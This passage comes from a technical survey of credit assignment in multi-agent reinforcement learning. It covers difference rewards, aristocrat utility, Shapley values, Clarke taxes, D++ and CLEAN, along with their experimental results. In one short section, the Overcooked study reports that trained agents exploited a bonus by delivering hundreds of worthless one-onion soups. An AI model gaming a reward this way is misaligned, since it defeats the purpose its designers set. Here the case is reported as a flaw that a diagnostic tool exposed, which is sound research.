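With the zero default, the nights an agent didn't attend contribute equally to both terms of D and cancel, so the agent can calculate its reward from the attendance on its own night. The team reward and the average default both require the attendance for all seven nights.

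The default also affects how noisy D is. In their paper on optimal reward functions, Wolpert and Tumer looked for the default that makes D most sensitive to the agent's own action. The exact calculation was too hard, so they made a series of approximations and arrived at the agent's expected action, the average of its actions weighted by how often it takes each. For an agent that picks nights at random, this is one seventh of a visit on every night. They used the same average for all agents and kept it fixed during learning.

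The aristocrat utility, from the same period of their work, averages the values of G instead of the actions. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, write it in the form

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σₐ pᵢ(a) G(a, z₋ᵢ)

where pᵢ(a) is the probability that agent i takes action a. The wonderful life utility measures an agent's action against one fixed alternative, while the aristocrat utility measures it against the agent's own usual behaviour. An action that does better than usual earns a positive reward and one that does worse earns a negative reward. The subtracted term still doesn't depend on which action the agent actually took, so the alignment proof goes through unchanged.

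Take a robot that flips a coin between the sites while the other three are at A. G is 4 if it goes to A and 6.9 if it goes to B, for an average of 5.45. It therefore receives −1.45 at A and +1.45 at B. The difference is 2.9, just as under D. But the noise is lower. When the other three robots choose at random, the variance of the aristocrat utility is 0.75, half that of D with absence as the default. As Deshmukh and colleagues explain, it is the most learnable of all the rewards that subtract from G a term depending only on the other agents' actions. (Wolpert and Tumer's average action comes very close here. Placing half a robot at each site gives a subtracted term that is always exactly 0.25 higher, which makes no difference to learning.)

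The drawback is that G has to be evaluated for every action the agent could have taken, and the probabilities change as the agent learns. This is trivial when the agent chooses between two sites, but not when its action is a paragraph of text. COMA, a widely used training method, avoids this by learning an estimate of the team's return and averaging that estimate over the agent's actions. Garrido-Merchán identifies COMA's "counterfactual baseline" as the difference-reward construction inside a policy gradient.

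Deshmukh and colleagues extend the aristocrat utility to teams that act in a fixed order, such as a chain of language models in which each reads what the earlier ones wrote. Later agents respond to what the agent does, so it makes little sense to hold their actions fixed, and the extended version fixes only the earlier actions. It subtracts the team's expected reward just before the agent acted, averaged over the agent's possible actions and the later agents' responses to each. An agent cannot affect what happened before its turn, so the subtracted term is again independent of its action. This deals with the robot 1 and robot 2 problem differently from the effect set, because the later agents' responses count towards the agent's credit without anyone having to list in advance what the agent affects.

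### Shapley values and payments that add up

The definition of D does not require the agents' rewards to add up to G. In the table for the four robots, the rewards add up to 5.8 at the best split, where the system yields 7.8, and to −8 with everyone at A, where it yields 4. When agents get in each other's way, the sum is less than G because each agent's reward is reduced by the harm it does to the others. When they help each other, the sum is greater than G. For example, if two agents produce 10 together and nothing apart, each has a D of 10, because removing either one would lose all 10.

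The Shapley value is a standard rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result, and the agents' shares always sum to that result. If the agents join one at a time and each is credited with what it adds on arrival, an agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. D is the credit it would get for arriving last. In the two-agent example, each adds 0 when it arrives first and 10 when it arrives last, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

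Garrido-Merchán gives an example of three agents that produce 4, 4 and 1 alone. Every pair produces 3 more than its members would separately, and all three together produce 14. The Shapley values are about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which sum to 14. The difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15. Difference rewards take less computation, because calculating D means comparing G with only one alternative, while the exact Shapley value requires an agent's contribution to every possible group of the others. With 20 agents there are more than half a million such groups, so methods based on Shapley values usually sample some of the orders of arrival.

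Garrido-Merchán describes the Shapley value as the principled version of the same idea. That seems right for sharing out credit, but using the Shapley value as a reward for learning agents can bring back the original problem. Suppose all four robots are at A. The first to arrive adds 4, the second 2, the third 0 and the last −2, so each robot's Shapley value is 1. This equals its local reward, because the robots at a site are interchangeable and their credits must sum to the site's yield, so each gets an equal share however the robots are split between sites. Robots that learn from their Shapley values therefore crowd into A as before, because the harm a newcomer does is shared among everyone at the site when it should fall on the newcomer.

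A designer of software agents can usually ignore the sum of the agents' rewards, because the rewards are only numbers that nobody has to fund. The sum matters if the rewards are paid in real money, or if another part of the training method treats them as shares of the team's result.

### Clarke taxes

D is also closely related to a payment rule in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. The designer has to ask the participants what they want, and they may lie. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) describes a family of solutions called Groves mechanisms, in which each participant's payment combines the value that the others get from the decision with a term that only the others' reports can affect. In one of these, the pivotal mechanism, better known as the Clarke tax, that term is the best total value the others could have had without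 the participant. Each participant then pays for the harm that its presence does to the others, and it can't gain by lying.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with an auction of two items. One bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11. Without the first bidder, the best allocation would give both items to the third, for a total of 9. In the actual allocation, the other bidders get a total value of 5, so the first bidder pays 9 − 5 = 4 and gains 6 − 4 = 2.

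Garrido-Merchán calls this tax and the difference reward the same formula. Both subtract a term that the agent cannot influence, which is the crucial feature. But when an agent is removed, D holds the other agents' actions fixed, while the Clarke tax lets them reorganise. If the first bidder disappears and the others' allocation stays fixed, item A goes to nobody and the total is 5, so the bidder's contribution is 11 − 5 = 6 rather than 2.

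This difference is large for learning agents. Suppose a designer rewarded each of the four robots with G minus the best total the other three could reach. Three robots do best with two at A and one at B, which yields 6.9. This figure doesn't depend on what the other robots are actually doing, so every robot would receive G − 6.9, which is the team reward minus a constant, with all of its noise left in. That isn't a problem for the Clarke tax, because it is designed to get honest reports. Wolpert and Tumer point out that designers who write their agents' rewards themselves don't need to elicit honesty.

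## What difference rewards achieved in experiments

### The bar problem

In 1999 Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested the difference reward (D) on the bar problem with 168 agents, in which crowding spoils a night at the bar. They trained one set of agents on the team reward, one on the local reward and one on D, with staying at home as the default action. They also tested a version where only one night of the week had any value. The table gives the results from *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*.

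| Reward | Average weekly G around week 2,000 in a typical run | Weeks to reach the best arrangement, all nights equal | Weeks to reach it, one night counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | under 220 | about 250 |
| Team reward | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Local reward | 3.25 | not reached | not reached |

The score of 6.01 for the team reward was measured while the agents were still learning. Over 50 runs, they eventually found the best arrangement, but took more than 30 times as long as agents trained on D. Agents trained on the local reward got worse as they learned, because when only one night counts, every agent gains by attending it. G is practically zero when all 168 attend that night, but would be about 15.5 with six visitors.

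Agents learn slowly from the team reward, G, because it is noisy. Suppose an agent is one of 24 visitors on a night. Its presence lowers G by 0.058, so its difference reward, D, is −0.058. If one more agent attends that night, G falls by another 0.052, but D only changes to −0.052. Changes in attendance on the other six nights also alter G but don't affect D.

In the version with one valuable night, the team reward worked well after 2,000 weeks when there were few agents, but worse as their number grew. The difference reward's results hardly changed with the number of agents, so the gap between the two widened. The local reward did badly however many agents there were.

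The thirtyfold gap may somewhat overstate D's advantage. All three sets of agents used the same learning rate and exploration schedule, although the team reward works best at a much higher exploration temperature than the others. Agents using the team reward might have learned faster if they had been tuned separately. The same researchers made a tougher comparison in their work on network routing, testing their learning routers against the conventional method of sending each packet along the apparently shortest path. Their routers achieved significantly better throughput, even though they had to predict delays that the conventional method received directly.

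Wolpert and colleagues also designed a task to make the difference reward fail. Each "leader" has two "followers" that always attend the night the leader picks, and G depends on where all three go. Calculating the leader's difference reward by removing only the leader from the record leaves the followers at the bar without their leader, which can never happen in the task. When the payoffs were chosen to exploit this, performance began low and declined. It reached the optimum when each trio shared one difference reward, calculated by removing all three agents together. The trios didn't have to be known in advance. Partway through some runs, a program grouped the agents whose past choices had been most strongly correlated, and performance quickly rose to the optimum.

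### Rovers with a limited view

Rovers that observe points of interest became another common test. In experiments by Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, rovers that collected tokens did better with difference-type rewards than with either the local or the team reward.

In a more realistic version, the value of an observation depends on how close the rover gets, and only the best observation of each point counts. Suppose one rover's view of a rock is worth 5 and another's is worth 2. The rock contributes 5 to G. Without the nearer rover it would contribute 2, so the nearer rover's D is 3. Without the farther rover it would still contribute 5, so the farther rover's D is 0.

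Now suppose the nearer rover can't see the other one. If it calculates D from what it sees, the calculation leaves out the observation the other rover would have made of the rock, so D is the full 5, the same as the local reward. A limited view brings D closer to the local reward, which makes it less noisy but also less aligned. Agogino and Tumer used their plots of these two properties to look for good compromises.

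### Shared pastures

*Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) compared the rewards in two simulated grazing games, running each method 50 times. In the Tragic Commons game, 20 agents each put up to six animals on one pasture. Each animal gains $1,000 in value if there are no more than 80 on the pasture. Every additional animal lowers the gain by $15 for all of them, so the best total is $80,000.

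If all 20 agents graze four animals each and one raises its herd to six, that agent gains $1,820 and the other 19 lose a total of $2,280. As expected, agents trained on the local reward overgrazed. They ended up with about 117 animals on the pasture and did worse than agents that chose at random.

The Shepherd game has 100 agents and nine pastures in a three-by-three grid. Each agent starts in one of four pastures and either stays or moves to a neighbouring one. A pasture with x herds yields x·exp(−x/4), which is highest at four herds. As in the bar problem, there are far too many agents for every pasture to hold the ideal number, so the best they can do is put four herds on each of eight pastures and the other 68 on the ninth.

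| Reward | Tragic Commons, one step | Tragic Commons, 12 steps | Shepherd game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $80,000 | $80,000 | 11.77 |
| Difference reward | $78,821 | $79,207 | 9.68 |
| Team reward | $79,367 | $78,657 | 7.23 |
| Random choices | $59,925 | $59,762 | 6.95 |
| Local reward | $51,617 | $49,282 | 6.26 |

In the Tragic Commons game, agents learned faster with the difference reward (D) than with the team reward, but the final results differed by less than 1%, and the team reward was slightly ahead in the one-step version. With only 20 agents, there was evidently little noise for D to remove. In the Shepherd game, agents using the team reward did barely better than random choice, while those using D reached 82% of the best possible value.

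D probably falls 18% short of the optimum because agents settle into poor arrangements that each has little to gain by leaving, as also happens with the team reward. Suppose the agents have crowded two pastures with 36 herds each and left four on each of the other seven. An agent on a crowded pasture has a D of about −0.001. Moving to a good pasture would lower this to −0.039, and moving to the other crowded pasture would raise it by only about 0.0002, far too little for a learner to notice. To reach the optimum, one crowd would have to join the other. Crowding two pastures limits the total to 10.30 and crowding three limits it to 8.83. D's average of 9.68 falls between these.

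Mannion and colleagues found that potential-based shaping, which leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, could beat D when the designer supplied good hints. When they told each agent its place in the best arrangement, the team reward reached 11.73. A cruder hint, a bonus for ending up in the middle pasture, gave 10.50. But when they applied that hint to the agents' moves instead of their positions, nearly all the agents went to the middle and the team reward was only 0.47. Such hints require some idea of what a good solution looks like, whereas D requires the formula for G.

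### Comparisons with current methods

Difference rewards have also done well against recent training methods on tasks where G is easy to recalculate. In *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to control teams of simulated robots. In one task, 12 robots follow 12 moving targets around a square 100 metres wide, and each robot can see only 10 metres. Each target counts towards G according to how close the nearest robot is, so a second robot following the same target adds nothing.

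To isolate the effect of the difference reward (D), the researchers replaced it with the team reward and kept the network and learning rule the same. The robots trained on D learned faster and tracked the targets better. They also beat MAPPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that combines the team reward with a centralised critic. With a different type of network, which takes in information from neighbouring robots, only the robots trained on D learned to track effectively. This is stronger evidence for D than the early experiments provide, because MAPPO is a strong baseline and the networks were matched.

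In the other task, which is similar to the rover problem, up to five robots cover a grid of 900 squares. Some squares are more valuable than others, and a square that two robots cover counts once. The robots trained on D again covered much more than those trained with MAPPO, but two recent methods from online optimisation also reached high coverage. A central planner that, unlike the robots, saw the whole grid did better than D on two of the three maps with a fixed team, and D came close on the third. The planner also relies on marginal contributions, since it chooses the robots' moves one after another, each time taking the move that adds most to G.

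Liu and colleagues then tested the tracking robots in teams of up to 48, without further training. These teams performed 50–65% as well as a central planner that had only the robots' own limited sensing. During training, a computer must evaluate G once for the whole team and once with each robot removed, or 13 times per step for 12 robots. After training, the robots act on local information alone.

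Both tasks are submodular, meaning that another robot adds less when more robots are already at work. For such tasks, Liu and colleagues proved that a simplified learner using marginal contributions achieves, on average, at least half the best possible G in a fixed situation, minus an error that shrinks with training. This learner adjusts its action probabilities directly, and the proof doesn't extend to their neural networks.

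A team can get stuck at half the best possible G. Suppose one vehicle can photograph either of two rocks worth 5 each, and a second vehicle can reach only the first rock. If the first vehicle photographs the first rock and the second stays idle, G is 5 when 10 was possible. Neither vehicle has a reason to change, because the second would add nothing by photographing the same rock again, and the first would gain nothing by switching to a rock of equal value.

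*Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies difference rewards to teams of drones that search for and follow unauthorised drones. However, the team reward is fairly easy to beat when agents seldom get in each other's way. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), drones carrying out missions learned faster and performed better with individual rewards than with a shared one. Comparing difference rewards only with the team reward therefore doesn't show whether the local reward would have been good enough.

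### Who gets credit for the steps in between

The experiments so far concern how to divide credit for G among the agents. In many tasks G changes only at the end of a long series of actions, so designers add smaller rewards for useful steps along the way, and these must be divided among the agents too. Urgun and Gungor (2026) tested how much it matters which agent receives these smaller rewards in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*.

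The main task was a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two chefs. One chef has the ingredients and has to pass them across the counter to the other, who cooks. The team receives a reward of 20 for each three-onion soup it delivers. The game also has built-in bonuses for steps such as putting an ingredient into the pot, but they go only to the chef who performs the step, so the chef who supplies the ingredients gets no bonus for handing them over.

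The team scored 65.6 on average when the bonuses were split equally between the chefs, and 0.4 when the same bonuses went only to the chef who acted. Urgun and Gungor repeated the test on a reward that a language model had written, which gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier for each useful ingredient in the pot. Giving all 6 to the cook reduced the team's score by 67.7, again to 0.4. The supplier stopped supplying, and useful ingredients in the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The team's total reward for each event was the same in both versions.

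The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote its rewards as short programs and revised them using a diagnostic tool. In the cooking game, the tool checked whether a reward favoured useful actions over useless ones. It showed that the built-in bonuses gave a reward of 5 for picking up a cooked soup even if nobody could use it. Teams trained on those bonuses had learned to exploit this. In 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

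In a foraging game, the tool measured how rewards divided credit between two agents that can only pick up food together. The hand-written reward gave an agent credit for approaching the food nearest to itself, even when this took the pair further from any food they could both reach soon. The revised reward applied a small penalty to such moves and gave more credit for progress towards a common target. The pair then collected 88% of the possible reward, compared with 66% under the hand-written reward.

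| Reward design | Cooking, separated chefs | Cooking, separate kitchens with shared pots | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Language model, revising from training statistics | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model with tools but no diagnostics | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with tools and diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The diagnostics came out ahead in all three tasks, by varying margins. With only five training runs per design, the 8-point lead in the second cooking task could easily be chance. In the first cooking task, doubling the training time narrowed the lead over the model that used training statistics to 4.9 points (168.0 against 163.1). The credit test is much more convincing because the score dropped in every run. Its result applies only to learners that keep a separate reward for each agent, since the difference would not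 affect a learner that adds the rewards together.

Urgun and Gungor did not include a difference reward among their designs. A difference reward calculated over a whole episode would credit both chefs in full, because removing either chef's actions would leave the team without any soup. One calculated at each step could fail in the same way as the built-in bonuses. When the cook puts an onion into the pot, the supplier's action at that moment contributes nothing, because its contribution came several steps earlier.

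### Robots that cannot recalculate G

In all of these tasks, a simulator can calculate G with one agent removed. Physical robots in a swarm usually can't, because each sees only its close neighbours and may be unable to communicate with the rest. Researchers have tried to overcome this limitation in foraging, where robots search for items and carry them to a base. Here G is the number of items the whole swarm delivers, which no single robot knows.

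A robot can, however, measure how long it spends avoiding collisions and how long it spends foraging. In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, Kaminka and Douchan (2025) showed that in their model a swarm collects more when its robots spend less total time on avoidance. Earlier swarms rewarded each robot for reducing its own avoidance time. Robots often did this at the expense of others, which could make the whole swarm perform worse. Kaminka and Douchan replaced this local reward with an approximate difference reward, which also accounts for how much avoidance the other robots would have needed if that robot were absent.

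Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, used an approximate difference reward in simulated swarms of 4 to 36 robots. The robots learned which way to turn when another robot came too close. One learning method, which kept a separate estimate for each of the 256 possible patterns of nearby robots, did much worse when a selfish reward replaced the difference reward. Shtossel and Kaminka's own method, which gives each of a robot's eight sensors a small learner and combines the learners' outputs, did about equally well with either reward, which they cannot yet explain.

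The experiments also included methods that did not learn, which helps show how much learning contributed. With the base in the middle of the arena and no more than 12 robots, turning in a random direction worked as well as any other method. A better reward for avoiding collisions can't help much when there are few collisions to avoid. A fixed rule, which steers each robot into the free space closest to its current heading, matched the eight-sensor method in two of the three arenas and generally beat it in the third. In the first arena, the method with 256 patterns overtook the fixed rule only when the swarm reached around 28 robots.

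Kaminka is more positive about the wider record in *Swarms can be rational* (2025), an overview of 15 years of such work. In those experiments, learning consistently outperformed hand-tuned collision avoidance, and later experiments with approximately aligned rewards did better than the earlier ones without them. Some of this evidence comes from Kaminka and Douchan's tests of their reward on physical as well as simulated robots. They found that the swarms generally did best when initially identical robots learned to respond to collisions in different ways.

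## Where difference rewards fail and how they have been repaired

The foraging swarms had to approximate the difference reward because no robot knew how many items the whole swarm had delivered. Missing information is a common obstacle to using D. Calculating D requires either a formula for G and a record of what every agent did, or a simulator that can replay the situation without one agent. A designer may have neither and see only the value of G that occurred.

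If a checker can grade any result a team produces, it can also grade what the team produces without a given agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares what a team achieves with and without one agent while the others stay fixed, which reveals agents that contribute nothing. Teams without such a checker have to estimate how they would have scored without the agent.

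### Estimating the missing term

In the method of Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, every agent does this for itself. The system broadcasts the value of G after each step. Each agent keeps a private estimate, Ĝᵢ, of the G that goes with its own situation and action, ignoring what everyone else did. In a task with a single state, Ĝᵢ is a running average of G for each action, updated much like a Q-value. The agent's reward is

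D̂ᵢ = G(z) − Ĝᵢ(cᵢ)

which is the G that occurred minus the G the agent expects when it takes its default action.

In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, agents using this estimate ended up doing practically as well as agents using the exact D, and almost ten times better than agents using the team reward. They took much longer to get there than with the exact D. Simulated rovers lost more:

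| Team | Performance relative to exact D | Gain over the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rovers | 88% | 23% |
| 100 rovers | 79% | 49% |

Colby and colleagues also took policies trained in simulation and ran them on five wheeled robots, which had to observe ten people standing around them. The robots observed nine of the people at first, and all ten after the people had moved.

The reason the method works is less clear. Suppose one of the four robots uses site B as its default while the other three flip coins. Its estimate for B settles at 6.75, the average G when it is there. If it goes to B, its reward ranges from −3.15 to 1.05, depending on the others, while the exact D would always be 0. The subtracted number doesn't respond to what the others are doing at that moment, so D̂ is roughly the team reward minus a slowly changing average, and it still contains the noise from the other agents.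 Subtracting an average can help in other ways. For example, if untried actions start with an estimate of zero and G is always positive, a learner may keep repeating the first action it tries. The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from such effects.

Colby and colleagues write that the approximation gives up the guarantee of alignment. In a million random rover situations, Ĝ agreed with the direction of the change in G 94% of the time with 10 rovers and 78% with 100. But these figures describe Ĝ, and the agent's reward subtracts only Ĝ's value for the default action. The agent's current choice hardly affects that value, so the cancellation in the alignment proof still nearly holds when one agent compares its own actions. A different weakness of the rover experiments was that an evolutionary algorithm chose among candidate neural networks using different baselines, because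 each network had its own Ĝ.

### Learned critics and reward networks

Neural networks can estimate the missing term from everybody's actions. COMA trains a centralised critic, Q(s, a), to predict the team's total future reward from the state s and the joint action a. Agent i then learns from

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

where πᵢ(b | s) is the probability that the agent takes action b in state s, and a₋ᵢ is the actions of the others. This is the aristocrat utility with Q in place of G. It covers later effects as well as immediate ones, because Q includes future rewards.

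But the critic is hard to train, because its target at each step is the reward just received plus its own prediction for the next step, so its errors feed back into its targets. The targets also shift as the agents change their policies. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, proposed using the reward function instead of a critic. If the designer knows that function, their method, Dr.Reinforce, calculates the aristocrat utility exactly at every step and adds up the discounted values over the rest of the episode. If not, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict the immediate team reward for a given state and joint action. This is simpler to learn, because it is ordinary regression with a fixed target for every example. The network takes all the agents' actions as input during training, so unlike Colby and colleagues' private averages,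 its estimate can account for what the others are doing and cancel the noise they add.

Errors in the reward network make the policy updates noisier but don't push them in a wrong direction on average. Castellini and colleagues proved that the average update is the same as under the team reward, however wrong the network is, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the action the agent took.

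The experiments compared the methods on a grid of 100 squares, with ten runs for each. In one task, agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. With three agents, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies, and Dr.ReinforceR matched the version with the exact reward function. Both fell short in larger teams, but Dr.ReinforceR stayed ahead of COMA at every size. The exact version still found good policies, so the shortfall came from the learned estimates.

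In the other task, a team of predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR performed as well as the exact version, or close to it, as the team grew. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than independent learners that used the team reward. Tuning could explain part of COMA's decline, since Castellini and colleagues chose every method's learning rates with three agents and kept them for the larger teams.

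Castellini and colleagues' measurements of prediction error fit these results. The reward network stayed accurate in the predator task. In the landmark task, its errors on randomly chosen situations grew with team size. Accuracy in these situations matters because the subtracted term uses rewards for actions the agents seldom take. COMA's critic was less accurate overall, especially in the landmark task. They also added artificial noise to the reward values in the subtracted term. Symmetric noise largely averaged out, but blanking out some of the values gave clearly wrong difference rewards.

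Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, consider tasks in which each agent has its own reward and G is the sum of these rewards. Their critic learns which agents' future rewards an agent's action can affect, and that agent's update leaves out the rest. In the example with ten separate groups of four robots, the method would remove the noise from the other nine groups, as D does, but without needing a formula for G. It outperformed COMA on a range of tasks. However, it needs each agent's separate reward, so a team that receives only a single total cannot use it.

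### When no single agent makes a difference

A difference reward can also fail when it is computed exactly. Suppose two robots each choose between a large site, which yields 10 only if both come, and a small site, which yields 1 per robot.

| Robots at the large site | D at the large site | D at the small site | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | – | 10 |

When both robots are at the small site, each receives a reward of 1 and G is 2. A robot that moves to the large site alone receives 0, so both stay. The reward is fully aligned, since moving alone also lowers G from 2 to 1. The robots have to move together to reach the best arrangement, where G is 10.

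Exploration may lead the robots to the large site. If a robot's partner visits that site with probability p, the robot's average reward there is 10p, which exceeds the small site's reward of 1 once p is above 0.1. Exploration is less likely to work when a task needs more robots, because they rarely all choose it at once by chance. Researchers call tasks that need several agents at once "tightly coupled".

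Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, changed the question that the reward answers. D compares the world with the agent to the world without it, while D++ compares the world as it is to one with extra copies of the agent:

D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] ÷ n

A robot alone at the large site has a D of 0. Adding one imagined copy there would raise G from 1 to 11, so its D++ is 10. At the small site, a copy would add only 1. Both robots now prefer the large site whatever the other does. Dividing by n, the number of copies added, makes the reward smaller when more partners are missing. Setting n to −1 removes one copy and turns the formula back into D.

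D++ alone would fail once the team is complete. When both robots are at the large site, a third adds nothing, so D++ is 0 while D is 10. The full method therefore calculates D first, then D++ with as many copies as the task could need. If D is at least as high, the agent receives D. Otherwise the method adds copies one at a time and gives the agent the first value that exceeds the previous one.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 simulated robots and ten points of interest. Three robots had to observe each point at once, or six in a harder version. They also tested it with nine robots of three types, on points that needed a mixture of types. D++ outperformed both the difference reward (D) and the team reward.

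The method gives up alignment to achieve this. When the first robot leaves the small site, its reward rises from 1 to 10 while G falls from 2 to 1. Leaving is a good choice if the partner follows, but if the partner has broken down, the robot will wait at the large site indefinitely.

### Choosing the imagined partners

Zerbel and Tumer studied hopeless tasks of this kind in *The Power of Suggestion*. Their robots watch polygonal structures that need one robot for each side, so a lone robot lacks five partners at a hexagon and two at a triangle. If a structure yields its value only when every side is watched, D++ gives a lone robot a fifth of the hexagon's value or half of the triangle's. The hexagon therefore still attracts lone robots if it is worth more than two and a half times as much as the triangle, although five partners are far less likely to turn up than two. They added a supervisor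 that sometimes chooses the imagined partners. For a hopeless task, it suggests partners that do nothing, which makes D++ zero. Teams with a supervisor settled on the preferred behaviour more reliably, but somebody has to know which tasks are hopeless.

Copies are also useless when a task needs partners of different kinds. If a point requires one robot with a camera and one with a drill, any number of imagined cameras adds nothing. In Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, each agent learns which types of partner to imagine. It counts how often each type has produced a reward and estimates the chance that type k is useful as

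(cₖ + αₖ) ÷ (n + Σα)

where cₖ is the number of successes with type k, n is the number of partners imagined so far, and the α values express the designer's initial beliefs. With three types, every α equal to 1, and five successes for drills in seven tries, the estimate for drills is 6/10. The agent samples from the whole range of plausible values instead of always picking the highest, so it keeps trying other types. In an exploration task with ten rovers, this beat random choice of partner types by over 40%, while ordinary D++ failed to coordinate the team. It still worked well with 15 types, when random choice had become much worse.

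Other repairs keep the definition of D and make the joint action easier to find. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer gradually change the size of the domain and the number of agents a subtask requires, which helps agents learn when rewards would otherwise be very rare.

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, apply the with-and-without comparison to exploration. When agents each look for observations that are new to them, they often search the same places. The new reward therefore takes the team's combined observations at one moment and asks how they would differ if one agent's observation had stayed as it was a step earlier. It scores the agent by

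log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ)

where oᵢ is the agent's observation, õᵢ is its previous one, and o₋ᵢ is what the others observe. The likelihoods come from counting similar observations earlier in the episode. During training the method reverses the sign and makes the result positive, so an agent earns more when its new observation is rarer than the old one would have been in that setting. Agents learned faster with this reward when most joint actions earned nothing, particularly in tightly coupled tasks, and adding a reward for individual novelty improved results further. The two robots would not receive a false promise of 10 from this reward. They would have more reason to try new combinations, but they would still have to come across the large site together.

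### Effects that arrive later

An action's effect on G may take several steps to appear. In the row of six squares, for example, agent 2 can go left for the token worth 10, which agent 1 could also reach, or right for the token worth 5. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) solves this problem by calculating D over the whole episode.

Agent 2's reward at each step is the value of the tokens the team collected minus the value it would have collected without agent 2, which is found by deleting agent 2's positions from the record and recounting. If agent 2 goes left, it takes the token worth 10 on the first move and receives 10. On the second move, agent 1 reaches the same square and finds no token. Without agent 2, agent 1 would have collected 10 there, so agent 2 receives 0 − 10 = −10, which brings its total to 0. Going right earns agent 2 a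 total of 5, so it goes right, and the team collects 15. Because each step has its own reward, an ordinary learner such as Q-learning can use these rewards, and they add up to D for the episode.

Tumer and Agogino tested 40 rovers on 400 squares and 100 rovers on 1,024. With valuable tokens concentrated in a corner, rovers did very well when trained on a difference reward that used the rover's absence as the default. Using a fraction of every possible move as the default worked even better and came close to the best possible result. In theory, the aristocrat utility should have done best, but it requires averaging over a rover's possible sequences of moves, and there are far too many of them. Tumer and Agogino averaged over only the latest move, and this reduced version did much worse than the fractional default.

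The recount is wrong if agent 1 would have reacted to agent 2's absence. Rerunning the episode from the moment of the choice lets the others react, but chance events may also turn out differently. If chance gives each run's result a variance of σ², the difference between the original and the rerun has variance 2σ² when their random draws are independent. If the two runs share their random draws and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth of what it is with independent draws, so a tenth as many reruns give the same precision.

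Simulation researchers have shared random draws between runs since at least the early 1990s. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies the technique to credit assignment for language-model agents. Its method, TWICE, replays what happens after a different choice, using the same random draws. TWICE works where the agent's tools give repeatable results or the designer has stored their outputs.

Another approach spreads a late reward over the steps and agents that led to it. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with the TAR² method. In a combat game and simulated football, TAR² learned faster and reached better final results than two earlier methods for the same problem. It is useful when only the final score is available and nobody can replay the game without a given player.

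### Other agents' exploration

D removes the noise from other agents' actions only when those actions don't interact with the agent's own, and some of the remaining noise comes from exploration. If 1,000 agents each try a random action 5% of the time, about 50 act randomly on each step. An agent can't distinguish these random actions from the ones its partners have learned to choose, so it learns what works best among partners who sometimes act randomly.

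In the climbing game, this can make agents abandon a good joint action. Both agents play u1, which earns 11, but agent 2 explores with probability ε, picking u2 or u3 with equal chance. Agent 1's average reward for u1 is then 11 − 26ε, because u1 earns −30 against u2. Its average for u3 is 5.5ε. Once ε is above about 0.35, agent 1 does better by switching to u3, even though u1 would earn 11 every time if agent 2 stopped exploring. The comparison is the same under D.

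In *CLEANing the Reward*, HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues had agents explore by calculating the rewards of alternative actions instead of trying them. CLEAN stands for "Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise". Every agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best. It then privately picks an alternative and calculates what reward that alternative would have earned with everyone else's actions unchanged. In the climbing game, agent 2 would always play u1, so agent 1 would receive 11 for u1 and could calculate that u2 and u3 earn −30 and 0.

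CLEAN rewards outperformed both the team reward and ordinary difference rewards in two domains. *CLEAN Rewards for Improving Multiagent Coordination in the Presence of Exploration* (HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer) applied them to a congestion problem with up to 1,000 agents. The method relies on a formula for G even more than D does, because no agent ever performs the alternative actions. A later version learns an approximation of G instead.

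Private exploration doesn't prevent agents from all changing their policies at once, as when the four robots all leave site A. To avoid this, the agents still have to change their policies gradually or at different times.

### Adding what the designer knows

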